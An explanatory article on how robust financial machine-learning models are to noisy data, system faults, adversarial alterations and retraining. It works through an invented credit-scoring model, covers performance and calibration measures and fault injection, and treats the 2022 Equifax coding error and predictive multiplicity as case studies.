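# Robustness of financial machine-learning models to noisy data, distribution shift and adversarial inputs

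## Financial prediction models and what it means to call one robust

Banks, payment firms and investment funds use predictive models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, whether a card payment is fraudulent, or how a share price will move. Developers fit a model to past cases with known outcomes, and the firm then applies it to new cases. The new cases may differ from the old ones because someone mistyped an income, a recession began, or an applicant deliberately altered a figure. A model is robust if its performance or its decisions stay within a stated tolerance under a stated set of such changes.

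### From score to decision

A model outputs a number, and a separate rule turns that number into an action. In credit scoring, the number is usually a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a fixed period. The lender approves applicants whose PD is below a cutoff and refuses the rest.

A small invented credit model, which will serve as the running example, shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs, the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments divided by monthly income) and the number of months the applicant has spent in the current job:

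log-odds of default = −2.2 + 3.0 × debt-to-income ratio − 0.02 × months in job

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of PD / (1 − PD), so PD = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). The lender refuses anyone with a PD of 15% or more. An applicant with a ratio of 0.30 and 24 months in the job has log-odds of −2.2 + 0.90 − 0.48 = −1.78, which is a PD of 14.4%, so the lender approves. But a PD of 15% corresponds to log-odds of about −1.735, only 0.045 higher, and a ratio about 0.015 higher would close that gap. For someone who earns 3,000 a month, this is roughly 45 more in monthly debt payments.

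The cutoff depends on how much the lender earns on a good loan, G, and how much it loses on a default, L. Lending is profitable on average when (1 − PD) × G is greater than PD × L, so the break-even PD is G / (G + L). A cutoff of 15% suits a lender that loses about 5.7 times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan.

In fraud and money-laundering detection, the cutoff often depends on how many alerts staff have time to review. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) studies a setting where about one transaction in a thousand is laundering and an analyst must review every alert. It sets the cutoff at the lowest score at which at least 90% of alerts in a validation period are genuine. It also reports how much of the laundering falls within the highest-scoring few percent of transactions, since a team with fixed hours reviews those first. In trading, a simple rule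 buys when the forecast return exceeds the cost of the trade, but many strategies scale the position with the forecast, so a small forecast error changes how much the fund buys without reversing the decision.

Accounts differ on how much of this runs without people. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which model outputs trigger credit approvals, blocked transactions and portfolio changes with limited human oversight. Firms themselves report less autonomy. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Adoption had reached 86% by the 2026 survey, but autonomous trading remained limited, according to *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite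 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026). Human review is only a partial safeguard, because reviewers usually look at the cases selected by the model's score.

### Tables and trees

These decisions are mostly based on tables, with a row for each applicant or payment and a column for each recorded fact. The columns mix amounts of money, counts, dates and categories such as card type, and their meaning varies between lenders. Neural networks did very well on images and text long before they did well on tables like these.

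In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of all reported AI uses, and transformers, the architecture behind large language models, for 10%. Gradient boosting usually combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no splits ("is the ratio above 0.35?") and outputs a number. The procedure starts from a crude prediction, such as the average default rate. It then fits a small tree to the remaining errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats these two steps many times. The resulting score changes in steps, which matters for robustness because a small change in an input either leaves the score unchanged or makes it jump.

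The lead of boosted trees has recently become less secure. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. The best was TabPFN-3, a neural network that its developers pre-trained on synthetic tables and that takes a lender's past cases as part of its input instead of being retrained on them. Its average ROC AUC (a ranking measure, explained below) was 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the boosted-tree programs. The margin was narrow, and the comparison used clean data. A lender that switched to TabPFN-3 because of this result could not assume that robustness results for its old trees still applied.

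### Measures of performance

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, is a poor measure for fraud detection because fraud is rare. Default is fairly common, with rates from 6.7% to 40% in the 14 datasets of Baesens and colleagues. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial models, used a card-payment dataset in which only 0.17% of records are frauds. A program that labelled every one of those payments legitimate would be 99.83% accurate and would catch no fraud. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025), five quite different models all scored at least 99.9%, but those scores are little evidence of how well any of them detects fraud.

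Three other quantities are more useful. Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate payments it flags. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. The table gives all three for 100,000 invented payments, of which 170 are fraudulent.

| Detector | Frauds caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
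| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.83% | undefined |
| 80% recall, 1% false positive rate | 136 | 998 | 98.97% | 12.0% |
| 80% recall, 2% false positive rate | 136 | 1,997 | 97.97% | 6.4% |

A useless detector can have the highest accuracy. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 2% doubles the number of false alarms.

ROC AUC summarises a model's performance over all possible cutoffs. It is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate, and equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case (a fraud or a default) above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The false positive rate divides false alerts by the huge number of legitimate payments, so ROC AUC can stay high even when analysts are overwhelmed by false alerts. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, reflects those alerts directly. Its baseline under random ranking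 is the share of positives in the data, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. The neural network in *FraudBench* had a PR-AUC of 0.683 on the card data, about 400 times the baseline, and 0.308 on a set of Lending Club loans with a 20% default rate, about one and a half times the baseline. A change in the fraud rate alone can therefore change PR-AUC, even if the model separates frauds from legitimate payments as well as before.

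Many papers prefer PR-AUC simply because positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, showed that this reason does not hold. They derived both areas in the same form, where the average runs over the scores s of the positive cases:

ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR(s)

PR-AUC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of [FPR(s) / share of all cases scoring above s]

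FPR(s) is the false positive rate with the cutoff at s. The division in the second line gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. This suits a fraud team that investigates only the top of the queue, but is less suitable for a lender if the costly errors are defaulters with low scores. It can also favour improvements for groups with more positives, which is a fairness problem in lending.

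Neither area measures calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Halving every PD leaves the ranking, and hence ROC AUC, unchanged, but a lender with a 15% cutoff would start to approve people whose real risk is 25%. Baesens and colleagues check calibration for a whole portfolio by subtracting the mean predicted PD from the observed default rate, so a positive result means the model underestimates risk. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in such an average. Expected calibration error avoids this by sorting cases into bands of predicted probability, taking the absolute gap between predicted and observed rates in each band, and averaging the gaps weighted by the number of cases.

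Fraud models are prone to poor calibration because developers often discard much of the legitimate data to balance the training set. This distorts the predicted probabilities, as *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) notes, so they need to be corrected afterwards. The same paper found that studies on the most popular card-fraud dataset hardly ever report their cutoff, so they probably used the software's default of 0.5.

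Expected loss is the PD multiplied by the loss given default (the share of the debt the lender fails to recover) and by the exposure at default (the amount owed at that point). If the applicant in the example would owe 10,000 at default and the lender would lose 60% of it, the expected loss is 0.144 × 0.60 × 10,000, or 864.

### The four parts of a robustness claim

"The model is robust" is an unfinished sentence. Someone has to say which model, under which changes, by which measure and within what tolerance. In symbols, a model f is robust on test data D if

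|M(f, c(D)) − M(f, D)| ≤ t for every change c in the set C

where C is the set of allowed changes, M the measure and t the tolerance. The structure is close to the one that Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, worked out for machine learning in general. They define robustness as the relative stability of a "target" under interventions on a "modifier", within a limited domain and up to a tolerance. For a finished credit model, the target is the measure, and the modifier and its domain together make up the set of allowed changes.

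The loan applicant shows why all four parts are necessary, because whether the claim holds can change even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the recorded ratio may be wrong by up to 0.01 in either direction, the PD stays below 14.9% and the loan is still approved, so the decision is robust. If the error can reach 0.02, the PD can rise to 15.2% and the loan would be refused, so the decision is not robust. But if the claim is about the PD itself, with a tolerance of one percentage point, it holds even with an error of up to 0.02, because the PD ranges only from 13.7% to 15.2%.

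For a whole portfolio, the natural measure is the flip rate, the share of cases whose decision changes. With errors of up to 0.02 in the ratio, decisions can change only for applicants whose PD lies between about 14.3% and 15.8%. Two lenders using the same model could report very different flip rates if one has many applicants near the cutoff and the other has few, so a claim of robustness also has to specify the test data.

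Published results vary just as much with the choice of measure. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a small neural network for credit default with slightly altered inputs. ROC AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658, a drop of about 10.5%, while expected loss rose by about 5% and expected calibration error by 78%. If changes of up to 10% were tolerated, the model would pass on expected loss and fail on the other two. Expected loss is calculated from the model's own default probabilities, so the 5% is a rise in the lender's estimate of losses, not in money lost. The paper does not name its dataset, so its figures are best taken as an illustration.

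The set of allowed changes can matter even more. In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues attacked the same neural network on the Lending Club data twice, with the same limit on the size of each alteration. When they altered records freely and then discarded any that were not valid loan records, an average of 3.7 successful flips remained. When they enforced the validity rules during the attack and altered only the fields that a borrower could influence, they obtained 2,832.3. The first number alone would make the model look very safe. The choice also affected how models ranked. On a dataset of online payments, the neural network ranked first and XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, ranked last under unrestricted alterations, but filtering out invalid records afterwards reversed the order. The second ranking is an unreliable measure of robustness, though, because the neural network's filtered PR-AUC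 of 0.432 is almost the same as its score on clean data.

A definition of robustness is not much help unless it specifies what should be robust and to what. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, report that an existing international standard describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no useful model could do. They separate "robustness of what" from "robustness to what" and argue that both depend on the use. Researchers also use the word to mean different things. Baesens and colleagues, for example, test robustness to class imbalance by removing defaulters from the data until they make up only 0.25% of cases, but this does not show a lender how well a model handles mistyped incomes.

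A model that approves everybody has a flip rate of zero under any change, so it is perfectly robust by that measure. A robustness claim must therefore be accompanied by performance on clean data or set its tolerance as a minimum level of performance. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) describes robustness as requiring both that performance be insensitive to uncertain conditions and that it stay at a satisfactory level while they vary.

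### Accident, a changed world and an adversary

Changes to a model's inputs come from three sources. Noise is accidental error, such as a typo, a missing field or a salary in the wrong currency. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, whether in the mix of applicants or in the link between their circumstances and default. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the model gives a wrong or more favourable output. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) groups the first two as non-adversarial. Separating them is useful in finance because a typo does not change the applicant's real risk, while a recession changes the risk of many applicants at once.

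The source of a change may not be clear from the number in the table. In the example, an applicant with a ratio of 0.32 and 24 months in the job has a PD of 15.2%, and one with a ratio of 0.31 has a PD of 14.8%. The lower ratio could come from a clerk's slip, a general rise in wages, or a debt that the applicant left off the form. Or the applicant may have paid off some debt, in which case the approval is not an error. Freiesleben and Grote discuss an intermediate case, in which people make small transactions to raise their credit score. The records are genuine, but they may no longer indicate what they did in the training data.

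The right test depends largely on the source of the change. An average-case test draws changes at random and reports the typical effect, while a worst-case test looks for the most damaging change in the allowed set. If errors in the first applicant's ratio of 0.30 are spread evenly between −0.02 and +0.02, the lender would wrongly refuse in about 12% of draws, since only errors above 0.015 lead to a refusal. In the worst case, the lender refuses. The 12% figure is more useful for clerical errors, but it is nearly irrelevant when someone chooses the alteration. Distribution shift does not fit either kind of test neatly, and is usually tested with data from a later period or with chosen scenarios.

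A worst-case test needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can change, what resources they have and what they want. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data. Few fraudsters know this much, but NIST studies such attacks because they test a system against the worst case. An attack is adaptive if the attacker also knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. A failed attack shows only that one search found nothing, and the 3.7 flips in *FraudBench* show how far a badly designed search can fall short.

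Bank supervisors also use the term "stress test" for a check on whether a bank's capital would absorb its losses in a severe scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices. A stress test of a predictive model checks whether the model's predictions and decisions would still be good enough under bad conditions. A capital stress test can itself depend on a predictive model. If a bank projects its recession losses with a PD model that underestimates defaults in recessions, its capital will look safer than it is.

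## Noise and faults in the input data

Lenders cannot check every figure they receive. Applicants round their incomes, clerks mistype them, credit bureaus send old balances, and software sometimes records a missing value as zero. Nobody intends these errors to change a decision. They affect a model in different ways, so a test designed for one kind can miss another.

### Random error, gaps, wrong labels and systematic faults

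Random measurement error makes recorded values too high as often as too low. A missing value is an empty field. A wrong label is an error in the recorded outcome, such as a loan that defaulted but is listed as repaid. A systematic fault changes many records in the same way at once. For example, a feed may stop updating (a stale feed), a supplier may switch units from months to years, or a program may overwrite real data with a placeholder value.

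Averaging works against random error because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a lender averages n independent measurements, each with a random error of standard deviation σ and a constant error b, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

Averaging several measurements reduces random error but does not remove an error that they all share. In the running example, the loan applicant's true debt-to-income ratio is 0.30, and the lender refuses the applicant if the recorded ratio exceeds about 0.315. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 0.03, the lender wrongly refuses the applicant 31% of the time using one measurement and 6.5% of the time using the average of nine. If a fault in the feed also adds 0.02 to every measurement, these rates rise to 56% and 69%. Averaging now makes a wrong refusal more likely because it brings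 the recorded ratio closer to 0.32, which is above the cutoff.

Collecting more training cases does not remove the effect of random error either. Random error in an input flattens its fitted relationship with the outcome, because part of the input's variation is unrelated to the outcome. If true ratios in the training data have a standard deviation of 0.10 and recording errors have one of 0.03, the coefficient shrinks by a factor of roughly 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.03²), or 0.92. The 3.0 in the example would become about 2.75. This does little harm as long as new records contain the same amount of error, but it becomes a problem if the lender starts to verify incomes and keeps the old model.

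The effect of a missing value depends on what the software substitutes for it. If the example applicant's 24 months in the job were missing and the system stored a zero, the PD would rise from 14.4% to 21.4%. If it filled in a typical value of 60 months, the PD would fall to 7.6%. Some boosted-tree programs, including XGBoost, accept missing values and learn from the training data which branch to send them down. But the model treats all empty fields alike, even though a question the applicant skipped may indicate something about risk and a server outage does not.

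Wrong labels distort what the model learns. Suppose a share a of good loans appear in the data as defaults, and a share d of defaults appear as good loans. The default rate that the model learns for borrowers with a true PD of p is

a + (1 − a − d) × p

If both shares are 5%, borrowers with a true PD of 14.4% appear to default 18.0% of the time, and the lender refuses them. If the data miss a fifth of defaults and contain no other errors, the same borrowers appear to default only 11.5% of the time. The ranking of borrowers survives in both cases, provided that the error rates are the same for everyone. When they differ between groups, the ranking can change as well. The test data usually contain the same wrong labels, so a good test result is no evidence that the labels are right. (Labels can also change their meaning over time, which is a form of distribution shift.)

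### Testing sensitivity to random error

A sensitivity test measures how much errors of a realistic size change a finished model's decisions. It starts with an error distribution for each field, which is best estimated by comparing the data with more reliable records. A lender, for example, can check a random sample of applications against payslips and bank statements, and record how often each field was wrong and by how much. Corrections that customers request are a useful second source, but they probably miss errors in the customer's favour.

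The tester then draws errors from these distributions, adds them to the records, and recalculates every field that depends on the altered ones. If the example applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 900 on debts, recording the income 5% too low raises the ratio of debt payments to income from 0.30 to 0.316, just enough for a refusal. If the model also used the ratio of the loan to income, the tester would have to recalculate that ratio in the same draw, because adding separate errors to the two ratios would produce a record that no single mistake could cause.

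Next, the tester rescores the altered records with the same model and cutoff, and repeats the draw many times. For the example applicant, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.03, the lender refuses the application in about 31% of redraws. The redrawn PDs lie between 12.4% and 16.7% in 95% of cases. With 1,000 redraws, the 31% estimate has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

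The report on the test should give the flip rate, the typical and extreme changes in PD, and the groups most affected. It should also separate wrong refusals from wrong approvals, because they cost the lender different amounts. An average over all applicants would hide differences between groups, which can exist even when their scores are the same. Suppose three applicants all have a ratio of 0.30 and 24 months in the job. The first has an income confirmed by a payroll record, with an error of 0.01, the second has the usual error of 0.03, and the third is self-employed, with an error of 0.06. Their refusal rates are 6.5%, 31% and 40%.

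The test is limited because it adds errors to recorded data that already contain some. It shows how stable the decision is around the recorded value, which may not be the true one.

A common shortcut is to standardise every column (subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation) and then add Gaussian (normally distributed) noise of the same size to all of them. This often misrepresents the errors in financial tables. Relative to each column's spread, it adds as much noise to a date of birth copied from a passport as to an income the applicant guessed. It also handles skewed columns badly. If a few high earners push the standard deviation of monthly income up to 4,000, noise of a tenth of a standard deviation is 400 for everyone, which is 27% of an income of 1,500 but only 2% of an income of 20,000. The method also turns counts and categories into impossible values, such as 2.3 late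 payments. A boosted tree that splits at 2.5 will treat 2.3 as 2, so the model may look insensitive to a field in which a real error, such as 3 instead of 2, would change the score.

The shape of the error distribution can matter more than any of this. Many fields in real data are exactly right in most records and badly wrong in a few. A normal error with standard deviation 0.03 has the same overall standard deviation as an error that leaves 99% of ratios untouched and gives the remaining 1% an error of standard deviation 0.30.

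| Applicant (24 months in job) | Clean PD | Refused with normal error | Refused with rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio 0.30 | 14.4% | 31% | 0.5% |
| Ratio 0.10 | 8.5% | practically never | 0.2% |

Modelling errors as normally distributed greatly exaggerates the risk for applicants near the cutoff and misses the risk for those far from it. Salt-and-pepper noise, which sets random fields to their highest or lowest values and is also used as an attack, is closer to some database errors, but it too needs a realistic rate.

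### How much noise credit scores contain

A credit score can predict risk poorly even if all the data behind it is correct. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) use "noise" in this broader sense, to mean the gap between the risk a score indicates and the borrower's true risk. They investigated whether this gap is wider for some groups of US mortgage applicants than for others.

They combined credit reports on 50 million anonymised consumers, from 2009 to 2017, with property records, lender information and a marketing database. The credit score was VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial product. They compared minority applicants with other applicants, and the lowest-income quarter with the rest.

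Their main difficulty was that nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so they checked whether each applicant fell at least 90 days behind on some other debt, such as a credit card or car loan, in the 24 months after applying. This substitute is itself a noisy label. They chose the stricter definition because counting a single missed card payment would have caught more of the people who default on mortgages, but also many who do not.

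The score's ROC AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter. To find out why, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using logistic regression, XGBoost and another tree method. Fitting a separate model for each group, or giving the smaller group more weight, made almost no difference to the gap. Differences in the length, variety and default history of credit files accounted for 46% to 53% of it. For example, minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts on file, and the score's ROC AUC was 0.72 for people with that few accounts, compared with 0.85 for those with 10 to 14.

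The rest of the gap was concentrated among people with no recorded default. Adding payday-loan records to the models did not narrow the gap, although wrong labels could explain this pattern because payday lenders often do not report defaults to the main bureaus. More volatile incomes could also explain it, since they would make a first default harder for anyone to predict, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

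To estimate what the noise costs, the study models a lender that sees a signal equal to the applicant's true creditworthiness plus random noise. With one signal, the lender's best estimate is

w × signal + (1 − w) × group average

where w = V / (V + N), V is the variance of true creditworthiness within the group and N is the variance of the noise. (The full model has a second signal, for everything else the lender knows.) The estimated standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others. Some invented numbers show the effect. If true creditworthiness has a standard deviation of 1, noise of 0.5 gives w = 0.80, and noise of 1.1 gives w = 0.45. An applicant whose signal is 2 units above the group average then has an estimate 1.6 units above it in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If the lender approves people who are at least 1 unit above average,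 it refuses the second applicant. Noise lowers approvals here because the cutoff is above the average. With a cutoff below the average, it would pull weak applicants up and raise approvals.

In the data, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. According to the model, making the scores equally precise for both groups would raise minority approvals by 8 percentage points and remove about half the difference in approval rates. Nearly half of that gain would come from fewer refusals of people whom a fully informed lender would have approved. The reduction was smaller for low-income applicants.

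The finding that scores predict less well for these groups is better supported than the estimate that noise accounts for half of the approval gap. That estimate assumes that risk and noise are normally distributed and that the market is competitive. It also relies on identifying borderline borrowers from the extra loans that banks make shortly before regulators examine their lending in poorer areas, a method that was statistically weak for low-income applicants. Both findings depend on ethnicity inferred from names and addresses and on income estimated by a credit bureau. A later study, *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States*, is better suited to examining bias in credit scores because it links credit records to census responses and tax returns for more than 20 million people.

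A sensitivity test would not reveal the problem that Blattner and Nelson describe, because stability under small errors does not show whether the file contained enough information. A file with one account can be completely accurate, and the decision based on it can have a very low flip rate, because there is little in the file to get wrong.

### Fault injection and fallbacks

Random draws are also a poor way to look for systematic faults, which are rare, affect every applicant at once and do not average out. Engineers instead use fault injection, which deliberately introduces faults one at a time into a copy of the system, usually run on a day or a week of past applications. This tests whether the system is fault-tolerant, meaning that under a stated set of faults it either keeps its decisions within tolerance or detects the fault and switches to a safe alternative within a stated time.

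For each fault, the tester records whether the fault was detected and how quickly, what the model produced in the meantime, and whether the fallback worked. The table shows some faults injected into the running example. The range check rejects ratios above 2 and job tenures that are negative or longer than 60 years.

| Fault | Ratio and months received | PD | Decision | Caught by range check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
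| None | 0.30 and 24 | 14.4% | Approve | – |
| Ratio sent as a percentage | 30 and 24 | about 100% | Refuse | Yes |
| Tenure sent in years | 0.30 and 2 | 20.8% | Refuse | No |
| Tenure a year out of date | 0.30 and 12 | 17.7% | Refuse | No |
| Debt feed down, zero stored | 0 and 24 | 6.4% | Approve | No |

The range check catches only the most conspicuous fault. With a boosted-tree model, even that fault might be hard to see in the scores, because the model treats a ratio of 30 like any other value above its highest split and returns an ordinary-looking PD. The failure of the debt feed is the most dangerous for the lender. With the ratio at zero, the example model's PD cannot exceed 10%, so the lender would approve every applicant until somebody noticed. Checks on the whole batch would be better at catching this failure. A lender could compare each field's average and share of zeros with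 those of recent weeks, and reject a feed whose latest update is too old.

Lenders have three common fallbacks when a data feed fails. They can hold decisions until the feed recovers, which is safe for a mortgage but hardly possible for a card payment that a shop expects to clear in seconds. They can refer cases to staff, but a fault that affects every case produces far more referrals than usual. If a lender receives 2,000 applications a day and its staff can review 100, one day's outage creates 20 days of work. They can also switch to a simpler model that does not need the missing field, but they have to fit and test that model in advance and give it its own cutoff. Simply deleting the debt term from the example formula would not work, because that has the same effect as setting the ratio to zero.

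Tests that break one field at a time can miss faults in components that several fields share, such as a currency table, a customer identifier or the system clock. Tests should also break these shared components.

### The Equifax coding error of 2022

In March 2022, a fault of this shared kind occurred at Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025) sets out the agency's findings, and Equifax accepted the order without admitting or denying them. On 17 March, Equifax changed the code of its Online Model Server, which calculated credit scores for lenders. Some scoring models then used a fixed date instead of the current date to calculate time-dependent inputs. Equifax applied scoring formulas such as FICO's to these wrong inputs and sold the resulting scores. It also sold some of the inputs themselves, which lenders and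 others used in their own scores.

The affected inputs included the age of a consumer's oldest account and the number of credit applications in the past month, according to an unnamed industry source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022).

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with that state, gives the most precise timeline. Equifax opened an investigation on 22 March, five days after the fault began, then partly fixed the fault on 6 April and fully fixed it on 8 April. Restoring the old code on 22 March would have ended the fault more than two weeks earlier, although Equifax may not have known the cause by then. Lenders heard of the problem only around 20 May, according to the same industry source.

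Estimates of the damage vary with what they count:

- About 12% of the scores issued in the period may have been wrong, according to Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), a notice from the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders.
- More than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 of them lost 25 points or more, as the CFPB reported from Equifax's own analysis.
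- Fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more, Equifax (2022) announced that August. It did not give the direction, so the figure may include scores that were too high.

Whether a shift matters depends on how close the applicant is to a cutoff. Lenders usually derive scores from the log-odds of default. On an invented scale where a 40-point drop doubles those odds, losing 10 points would raise the example applicant's PD from 14.4% to 16.7%, enough for a refusal. Losing 25 would raise it to 20.6%. Someone with a PD of 3% would still be approved after either loss. Equifax expected only a small number of people to have received a different credit decision. The CFPB concluded that thousands may have been offered worse terms. Neither published a flip rate, which would have required the cutoffs and pricing rules of every lender involved.

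The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live scoring server, lacked reasonable procedures for updating the code, and committed an unfair practice under federal law. The CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* shows that the $15 million penalty also covers failures in handling consumers' disputes, so it does not measure the cost of this error alone. Pennsylvania obtained $485,000 and a promise to review code before release and train staff to keep test and live systems separate. Under the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Equifax agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action while denying liability. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that the court gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026.

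Fannie Mae's response is an example of a fallback applied after an error. Its *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) told lenders to obtain corrected scores, which Fannie Mae used to set its prices. Lenders did not have to reassess the loans, and a loan remained eligible even if the corrected score fell below the minimum. This was reasonable for existing loans, but it did not help applicants whom lenders had refused because of a wrong score, since they had no loan to reprice.

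A second Equifax fault from the same month, which duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 consumer files, took much longer to clean up. The CFPB found that Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but was still removing duplicates in November. Errors written to stored data remain after the code is fixed, so a fault-injection exercise should also measure how long it takes to repair the records.

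### Tests that could have caught the error

The Equifax error was in the code that prepared inputs for the scoring formulas, which themselves worked as designed. Testing the formulas alone, with Gaussian noise or any other method, would not have found it.

The obvious test is a replay, in which the bureau scores the same consumer files with the old and new code before release and investigates every difference. Equifax made nearly the same comparison in 2022, when it compared the affected scores with simulated corrected ones, and the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* uses that analysis to define the class. Such a comparison before 17 March would very likely have revealed a fault that changed around 12% of scores.

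A replay would have missed the error if the fixed date had been the date of the test, because the old and new code would have agreed that day and the error would have grown only as time passed. In the running example, a clock that stopped today would make no difference at first, but after about ten weeks the applicant's recorded tenure would be short enough for a refusal. A good replay therefore also moves the system clock forward by a day, a month and a year, and checks that the age of every account increases by the same amount. This test takes little effort and would catch a frozen date whatever that date was.

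Only the bureau could have run the replay, because lenders had neither version of the code. Lenders could have monitored the scores they received, but the error would have been hard to detect from the average. The industry source quoted by National Mortgage Professional said that about 88% of mortgage scores did not change and fewer than 1% changed by more than 20 points. Even if every change was downward, the average score probably fell by no more than about 2 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the average for 1,000 applicants varies by about 3 points through chance. A lender that also bought scores from the other two bureaus could have compared each applicant's scores across bureaus, because those differences vary much less than the scores themselves.

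Equifax maintained that the information in the credit reports themselves was unaffected. A lender that received both the report and the calculated inputs could therefore have worked out the age of the oldest account from the opening dates in the report and compared it with Equifax's figure. Checking a few dozen files might have been enough to expose a wrong date. A lender that bought only the score could not make this check and depended on Equifax to test its own code.

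## Stability of decisions when a model is retrained

A lender's model depends partly on chance, including which past loans happened to be in the training sample. Suppose a developer refits the example model on another random sample of the same lender's past loans and obtains

log-odds of default = −2.3 + 3.1 × debt-to-income ratio − 0.015 × months in job

The lender's decision changes for two applicants whose records are the same as before. The example applicant, with a ratio of 0.30 and 24 months in the job, now has a PD of 15.1% instead of 14.4%, and the lender refuses the loan. Another applicant, with a ratio of 0.18 and 2 months in the job, goes from 15.4% to 14.5% and gets the loan.

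Stability is agreement between models that a firm could equally well have deployed. These models share the same data and method but differ in the random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices), the sample of past cases, or a minor setting such as the depth of the trees. Sensitivity, by contrast, is how much a fixed model's output changes when its input changes. A single decision tree with a few coarse splits has low sensitivity because most small input errors don't change its output, but it can still be unstable because retraining can put the splits in quite different places.

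### Disagreement, ambiguity and discrepancy

The disagreement rate is the share of applicants for whom two models lead to different decisions. Suppose a lender tests models A and B on 1,000 past borrowers, and each model makes the right decision for 700 of them, approving those who repaid and refusing those who defaulted.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 660 | 40 |
| A wrong | 40 | 260 |

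The models have equal accuracy but disagree on 80 borrowers, or 8%. Exactly one model is right in each of these cases, so their accuracy is equal as long as each is right on 40 of them. Each model is wrong about 300 borrowers, so if A and B had no errors in common, they would disagree on 600. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proved that the rate of disagreement cannot exceed twice the baseline model's error rate plus the permitted gap in accuracy. For a baseline model that is wrong 30% of the time, this limit is at least 60%, which is very loose.

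They also defined two measures for the set of all models whose error rate is at most a stated tolerance above the baseline's. The baseline is the model the firm would normally deploy.

ambiguity = share of people whose decision changes under at least one model in the set

discrepancy = largest share of people whose decision changes by switching to a single model in the set

Suppose a third model, C, is also right for 700 borrowers and disagrees with A on 80, including 30 of the borrowers on whom A and B disagree. Discrepancy is still 8%, but ambiguity rises to 13%. Ambiguity can rise but never fall as a search finds more models, and one unusual model is enough to add a person to the count. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly notes that even when many good models exist, their predictions may overlap so much that they disagree far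 less than in the worst case.

The conflict ratio is more informative about an individual. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define it as the share of models in the set that give the less common decision for that person. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly split. Lenders that set interest rates by risk also care about changes in the PD that don't affect the decision. For them, *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) offers a version of ambiguity that counts everyone whose PD changes by at least a chosen amount.

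### Early experiments

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described the existence of many equally good models and named it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recounts that Bruce Hoadley of Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, had already found that credit-scoring models he fitted with 27 to 36 borrower characteristics all performed the same on test data.

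Hoadley's result concerned overall performance. Marx and colleagues measured how predictions for individuals change between similarly accurate models, using eight datasets on reoffending and missed court dates in the United States. For each person, they searched for the most accurate linear model that would reverse that person's prediction, and checked whether its error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. Ambiguity, the share of people for whom such a model existed, ranged from 4% to 53%. On one set of 5,380 defendants, where the best model was wrong about a third of the time, ambiguity was 44%. Discrepancy, the largest share of predictions that could change by switching to a single competing model, was 17%. When they instead fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings, ambiguity was 10% and discrepancy 7%. This method misses some competing models,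 but the lower figures are probably closer to what a developer would meet in practice.

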